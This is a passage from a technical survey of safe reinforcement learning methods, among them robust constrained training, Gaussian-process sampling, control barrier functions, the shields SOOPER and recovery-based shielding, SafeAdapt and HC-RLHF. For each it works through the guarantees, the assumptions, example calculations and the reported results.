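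CRPO alternates between raising reward and lowering cost, and Ma and colleagues adapt it to worst-case values to avoid multipliers. They prove that their method, RRPO, converges to a nearly optimal policy that exceeds the limits by at most a chosen tolerance. The conditions of this proof matter because, given the hardness result, no fast method is likely to succeed on every robust problem. In a grid world and a hill-climbing car task, RRPO stayed safe under the worst-case physics, while the original CRPO could break the limit. The guarantee doesn't cover an oil spill that the designer left out of U. A larger U covers more accidents, but it sacrifices more reward and may leave no policy that meets the limit.

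### A sample of possible environments

Checking every environment in a large set is usually impossible. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* checks a finite sample instead. It models the physics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state after each action and gives a margin of uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw M complete versions of the dynamics, f₁ to f_M, from the Gaussian process.
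2. Find the policy with the highest reward under the average prediction, subject to J_C(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every m.
3. Run this policy for an episode, update the model, and clip each sampled version to the new margins of uncertainty.

Step 2 also requires the policy to visit states where the predictions are still uncertain, so that it keeps learning. Training stops when no policy can meet this requirement within the cost limit.

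With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost under the true dynamics is at most d in every episode, including those during training. The proof relies on drawing enough samples that at least one lies within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. A policy that is safe in all the samples is safe in that one, and the margin Δ covers the remaining difference:

Δ = ζ√n × T²c_max/σ,

where n is the number of state variables, T the episode length, c_max the highest cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the noise. With n = 4, T = 100, c_max = 1 and σ = 0.1, Δ is 200,000ζ. To keep the margin at 2, one sample has to match the true dynamics to within 0.00001, a ten-thousandth of the noise.

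The required number of samples can be very large. It depends on ζ and on B, a bound on how far the true dynamics depart from the initial model. With B = 2, δ = 0.05 and four state variables, the part of the formula that involves only B alone requires about 8,900 samples. The paper acknowledges this and reports that far fewer samples were enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover those smaller numbers.

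In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, the method satisfied the constraint at every iteration across five seeds. A version that checked only the average prediction violated it in both tasks. The researchers also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around an obstacle, using an ensemble of neural networks in place of the Gaussian process. The car improved on its initial policy and stayed safe in three runs. Checking only the ensemble's average led to higher costs.

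The theorem assumes that B is correct and that at least one policy is safe under every dynamics the initial model allows. It also assumes that the dynamics stay the same. If the floor became wet halfway through training, the algorithm would keep clipping its samples to margins learned on the dry floor.

### Barriers and braking distance

One common kind of shield checks actions with a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. In its simplest form, the barrier inequality is

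dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. If the inequality always holds, h is at least h(0)e^(−αt) after time t, so a robot that starts safe stays safe. At each moment, the shield picks the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies the inequality.

Suppose a robot is driving straight towards a hazard zone at speed v, from a distance x, and can brake at up to 2 m/s². It needs v²/4 metres to stop, so a suitable barrier function is h = x − v²/4. When the robot brakes at a rate b, h changes at the rate −v + vb/2. With α = 2, the barrier inequality becomes

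b ≥ 2 − 4h/v.

At 2 m/s, the robot needs 1 metre to stop, and the shield requires the following braking.

| Distance to the zone | h | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 | none |
| 2 m | 1 | none |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 | 1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | 2 m/s² |

This guarantee covers every moment of every episode, however badly the policy was trained. But it holds only if the brakes slow the robot as quickly as the shield assumes. On a wet floor where the brakes provide only 1 m/s², stopping from 2 m/s takes 2 metres. The shield doesn't yet require braking 2 metres from the zone, so the robot slides into it. Designing the shield for 1 m/s² would prevent this, but the robot would also have to slow down earlier on dry floors.

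The function h has to include speed because braking does not change the robot's position immediately. If h were the distance alone, its rate of change would be −v, and the inequality would not contain the braking rate. In *Learning Differentiable Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022) handle such cases by including higher derivatives of h in the inequality. They also show that the constants, which play the role of α, do not transfer well. Constants tuned for one obstacle caused a large detour around another, and they warn that a fixed choice can even fail to keep the system safe in a new environment. They therefore train a network to choose the constants for each environment, but still assume known physics.

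### A safe policy in reserve

A shield can also enforce a limit on total cost. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use a cautious policy that is already safe as a fallback while a new policy learns. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the fallback policy. If the total exceeds the limit, the fallback policy takes over. For example, with a limit of 25 and a cost so far of 12, the robot takes the action if the estimate is 10 but switches to the fallback policy if it is 14.

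With probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER keeps expected cost within the limit in every training episode. The proof assumes that the physics is smooth and that the fallback policy is safe under all physics that is plausible under the initial model. If a change in the environment made the fallback policy unsafe, the guarantee would not hold. Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER achieved higher rewards and better safety than other safe exploration methods on Safety Gym and other simulated tasks. They also tested it on a real robot.

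*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies a similar idea to unsafe states instead of total cost. The designer supplies a simple backup controller and a region in which it can keep the robot safe indefinitely. Before each action, Gaussian process models predict what would happen if the robot took the action and then switched to the backup controller for N steps. An ellipsoid around each predicted state represents the uncertainty. If no ellipsoid contains an unsafe state and the last one lies inside the designer's region, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

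If each check fails with probability at most ε, the probability of an unsafe event in T steps is at most εT. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ε is 0.0001 and an episode has 1,000 steps, so at least 90% of episodes should be safe. This is a chance constraint, which limits the probability of an unsafe event rather than the average cost. The guarantee assumes well-calibrated models, disturbances within a known range, and prediction errors that are close to normally distributed.

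The stated bound may also be too optimistic. The formula sizes each ellipsoid using the normal distribution of a single variable, which limits the chance of crossing one flat boundary at one moment, but a 100-step recovery near several boundaries has hundreds of chances to cross one.

The measured results were better than the bound. The table gives the estimated probability of staying safe at the end of training, followed by the average reward, over five runs.

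| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 100%, 200 | 100%, 200 | 91%, 188 |
| The same, at a target speed | 100%, 31 | 98%, 152 | 81%, 171 |
| Steer around an obstacle (second layout) | 100%, 23 | 94%, 15 | 0%, 34 |
| Drive with a speed limit | 100%, 23.0 | 97%, 22.9 | 0%, 22.9 |
| Hopper | 100%, 1,000 | 98%, 1,005 | 0%, 624 |

PPO-Lagrangian may have met its cost limit despite scoring 0%, because a limit on expected cost can allow a brief unsafe event in every episode. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also had no backup controller.

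Despite the shield, some violations occurred early in training, before the models were well calibrated. With Hopper, the shield intervened at every step, so the reward of 1,000 came entirely from the backup controller, not the learned policy. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that complex robots may need better backup controllers that work over larger regions.

### Updates that preserve earlier safety

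None of these methods stops later training from making the policy itself unsafe. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) restricts the network's weights to prevent this. The designer first marks every unsafe action in every state of the original task. The algorithm then computes a range for each weight such that any network with all its weights in range chooses a safe action in all of those states. If later training pushes a weight out of its range, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest end of the range.

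SafeAdapt certifies a state using the total probability of the safe actions in that state. Suppose three of four actions are safe. If their total probability exceeds 75%, at least one of them has more than 25%, while the unsafe action has less than 25%, so the most probable action must be safe. The guarantee is deterministic and covers every marked state, so it holds for any distribution of starting states in the original task.

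SafeAdapt's guarantee applies only if the agent always takes its most probable action. If the agent sampled actions from its policy instead, it could choose an unsafe action almost a quarter of the time in a given state. SafeAdapt also needs a finite list of states, at least one safe action in each, and an original policy that passes its check.

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake, a grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes in the ice. The new task had holes in different places. They compared SafeAdapt with ordinary PPO and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered in the original task. They averaged each result over ten seeds.

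| Method | Original task: marked states with a safe choice | Original task: safe episodes | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

On an 8 × 8 grid, SafeAdapt remained fully safe on the original task but did slightly worse on the new one. The guarantee does not cover the new holes, so an agent could fall into them during or after training. Changing the physics of the original task could also invalidate the guarantee, because an action marked as safe might become unsafe.

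### A test before release

A Seldonian algorithm either returns a model that has passed a statistical safety test or returns no model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies this approach to language models with a method called HC-RLHF. It splits the prompts into one set for training and another for the test. Training uses a Lagrange multiplier to enforce a pessimistic constraint,

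average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ,

where τ is the cost limit and K depends on the confidence level and the number of prompts. The finished model then responds to m test prompts. The developer releases it only if

average cost + t × s/√m ≤ τ,

where s is the standard deviation of the test costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution.

Suppose τ = 0, s = 10 and m = 4,000. At 90% confidence, t is about 1.28, so the average cost on the test prompts has to be at or below −0.2. With a batch size of 100, the formula gives K = 0.56, so the average cost in training has to be below −5.6. The stricter training limit makes up for reusing the training prompts many times, which can make a model look safer than it is.

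The whole procedure has at most a δ probability, here 10%, of releasing a model with an expected cost above τ. The share of released models that are unsafe can be higher than 10%. If training always produced models slightly above the limit, up to 10% of them would pass the test, and every released model would violate the constraint. Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee, because a developer who tested ten such models on fresh prompts would have up to a 65% chance of at least one passing.

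In 30 trials with the small language model Qwen2-1.5B, HC-RLHF never released a model that broke the limit. This is consistent with the guarantee, but all 30 models passed the test, so the trials did not show whether the test would catch an unsafe one. In single runs with Llama 3.2-3B, both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met limits of −9 and −12. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's response more harmless 46 times and less harmless 29 times, and more helpful 55 times and less helpful 30 times.

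HC-RLHF's test applies only to prompts from the same distribution as the test set, and the paper warns that new phrasing or adversarial prompts could weaken the guarantee. As with Certifiable Safe RLHF, the guarantee covers the cost model's scores. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on rankings alone, without the safe and unsafe labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF. Passing the test therefore shows that the average score is low, but people would have to label responses to determine what a score of 0 means.

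### Combining these methods with PPO-Lagrangian

An acceptance test is the easiest addition because it does not change the training algorithm. Suppose the real cost limit for a robot is 25. The designer trains PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 20, freezes the policy and runs 400 new episodes. If costs have a standard deviation of 30, a one-sided t-test puts the 95% upper bound about 2.5 above the measured average, so the policy passes if its average cost is 22.5 or less. The t-test is unreliable when a few rare episodes account for most of the cost. Hoeffding's inequality is an alternative, but it needs far more episodes.

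Adding a shield during training can interfere with the multiplier. If the shield blocks every unsafe action, the measured cost is zero and λ falls, so training does little to make the policy itself safe. The robot would then depend on the shield permanently. To avoid this, the designer could add a cost for each intervention, or measure the policy's cost without the shield in a simulator. Kwon, Lamp and Feng's glucose shield avoided the problem because they added it after the policies were trained.

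PPO-Lagrangian can also train in several simulated environments at once, with a separate multiplier for each. If the policy exceeds the limit on a wet floor, the multiplier for that environment rises, even if the policy is well within the limit on a dry floor. Every update needs episodes from every environment, and the duality gap can still prevent training from finding the best policy.

SafeAdapt fits less well because its guarantee requires the agent to take its most probable action, while the best policy under an expected cost constraint may need to act at random, as at the fork. If the robot took the short route with 51% probability, always choosing the most probable action would raise its expected cost from 10.2 to 20.

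The loss of reward varies widely among these methods. On the cart task with a target speed, Goodall and Belardinelli's shield earned a reward of 31, compared with 171 for PPO-Lagrangian. SafeAdapt lost no reward on the small Frozen Lake grid, and HC-RLHF did better than Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness in GPT-4's evaluations.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumption | Measured result | What would void it |
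|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust constrained training | Expected cost within the limit in every environment in the set, if training finds such a policy | The set contains the real environment | RRPO stayed safe under worst-case physics in two small tasks | Physics outside the set |
| Sampling-based training | Expected cost within the limit in every episode, with probability at least 1 − 2δ | Bounded error in the initial model, enough samples, and a policy known to be safe | No violations in two simulated tasks | A larger model error, or physics that change during training |
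| Control barrier function | The system never leaves the safe set | Known physics and sufficient control, such as strong enough brakes | Constants tuned for one obstacle caused a large detour around another | Weaker brakes than assumed |
| SOOPER | Expected cost within the limit in every training episode, with probability at least 1 − δ | A fallback policy that is safe under all plausible physics | Safer than other exploration methods, with higher rewards | A change that makes the fallback policy unsafe |
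| Recovery-based shield | A stated minimum probability of avoiding unsafe states throughout an episode | Calibrated models and a valid backup controller | 100% safe at the end of training in all ten tasks, but with earlier violations | Badly calibrated models, larger disturbances, or removal of the shield |
| SafeAdapt | The most probable action is safe in every marked state of the original task | A complete list of unsafe actions and no random choice of actions | 100% safe episodes on the original task, against 10% for ordinary PPO | New hazards, changed physics or sampled actions |
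| HC-RLHF | At most a 10% chance of releasing a model whose expected cost exceeds the limit | Independent test prompts from the distribution met in use, and a meaningful cost model | No failures in 30 trials | New kinds of prompts, further training or repeated attempts to pass |
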